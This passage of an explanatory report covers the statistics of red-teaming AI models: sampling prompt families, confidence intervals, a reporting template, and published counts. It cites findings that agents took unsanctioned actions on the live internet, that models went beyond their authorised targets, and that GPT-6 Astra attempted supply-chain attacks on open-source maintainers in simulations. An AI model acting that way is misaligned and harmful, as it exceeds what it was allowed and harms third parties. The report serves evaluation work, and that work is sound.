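| These 6,000 prompts | 0.08 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| New prompts from these 60 families | 0.09 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| The whole catalogue | 0.40 | 0.2% to 1.8% |

If the catalogue matters most, the evaluators should use 120 families with 50 prompts each. This keeps the number of responses the same and reduces the last standard error to 0.29 points.

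After the first stage, 5,892 prompts have no failures, of which 192 are fragile. The evaluators divide the 8,000 remaining responses as follows.

| Prompts without a failure so far | Number | Selected | Runs each | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the six families with failures | 492 | All | 10 | 4,920 |
| In the other 54 families | 5,400 | 308 at random | 10 | 3,080 |

The first group yields about 171 of the 192 hidden failures. Using the same 8,000 responses on 800 randomly chosen clean prompts would find about 23. The example is a favorable one, because the family alone shows where all the hidden failures are. In Broadwater and Broadwater's data, a ranking found a much smaller share.

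The random group is a check on the ranking. In this example, none of its prompts fail, so with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.97% of the prompts in the 54 clean families would fail within ten runs. That could still be as many as 52 prompts.

People then review every flagged response, about 500 across both stages. Only the first stage can give the overall failure rate. Pooling both stages would inflate it to 2.5% (about 504 failures in 20,000 responses), because the second stage deliberately sampled families that fail. Reweighting the second stage wouldn't give the overall rate either, because prompts that had already failed could not be selected for it.

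The evaluators can report a failure rate of about 1% for these 60 families, a much rougher figure for the catalogue, and a list of about 279 prompts that are known to fail. They can't call the other 54 families safe, because 100 prompts without a failure put a family's rate below 3.0% if the evaluators named that family in advance, and below 6.8% after a Bonferroni correction for 60 families. They also can't estimate how often users would meet a failure unless they replace the equal weights with shares of real use.

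If the first stage had produced no failures, the 95% upper limits would have been 0.05% for the average over these 60 families, 3.0% for each family and 4.9% for the catalogue. For the catalogue limit, each family counts only once.

Adaptive campaigns need a separate budget and a separate line in the report, because their probes can't be added to these trial counts.

### What to report

Kaur proposes a template of 22 items for a clean red-team result, to be completed for each harm category. Most of the items are numbers that developers already have. Combined with the requirements of the plan above, the essential ones are:

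- the claim, the population of prompts it covers and the weight of each family
- what counts as one trial, with the exact numbers of families, prompts, runs per prompt and campaigns
- the exact number of failures in the same unit, overall and by family, and how many prompts failed more than once
- the confidence interval, the method behind it, whether it is one-sided and how it allows for clustering
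- how evaluators chose the prompts, with selection probabilities where they were unequal, and separate results for any stage that went looking for failures
- the planned sample size, the stopping rule and the smallest difference that the test could reliably detect
- the grader's error rates and how many flagged responses people reviewed
- the model version, temperature, system prompt and active safeguards
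- for campaigns, the success rates of the same procedure on a faulty and a sound reference model

Kaur recommends giving the Clopper-Pearson interval for the actual counts and, where clustering matters, a second interval from a beta-binomial or similar model.

### Current practice

Published results rarely include all of this. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents gave the information on clustering needed to interpret such a rate.

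Evaluators publish usable counts for some expensive tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts when the UK AI Security Institute tested it. The institute also gave separate counts of runs and actions in its report on the agents that acted on the live internet.

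The largest recent count comes from OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The software security company Socket gives the numbers as 34 flags in 54,218 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The table treats every trial as independent, counts at most one flag per task and assumes that Sol attempted the same number of tasks.

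| Result | Trials | Count | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 completes the simulated network attack | 10 attempts | 2 | 6% to 51% |
| Agents take unsanctioned action on the live internet | 122 runs | 10 | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| Astra receives a more serious flag | 54,218 tasks | 34 | 0.045% to 0.088% |
| Sol receives a more serious flag | 54,218 tasks | 73 | 0.107% to 0.169% |

The coding simulation is large enough to compare two rates near 0.1%, which takes about 37,000 independent trials per model. Assuming the trials are independent, Astra's flag rate is 53% lower than Sol's, with a 95% interval of 30% to 69%. The evidence is weaker if similar tasks tend to produce similar flags. A design effect of four would widen the interval enough to include no improvement.

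OpenAI also built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the company says that Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and Astra 0% of the time. That sentence doesn't give the number of trials, so readers can't use it to calculate an upper limit on Astra's true rate.

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two findings come from different tasks and conditions, so they don't contradict each other. OpenAI had already stated, in a note added to its system card on 9 September, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.
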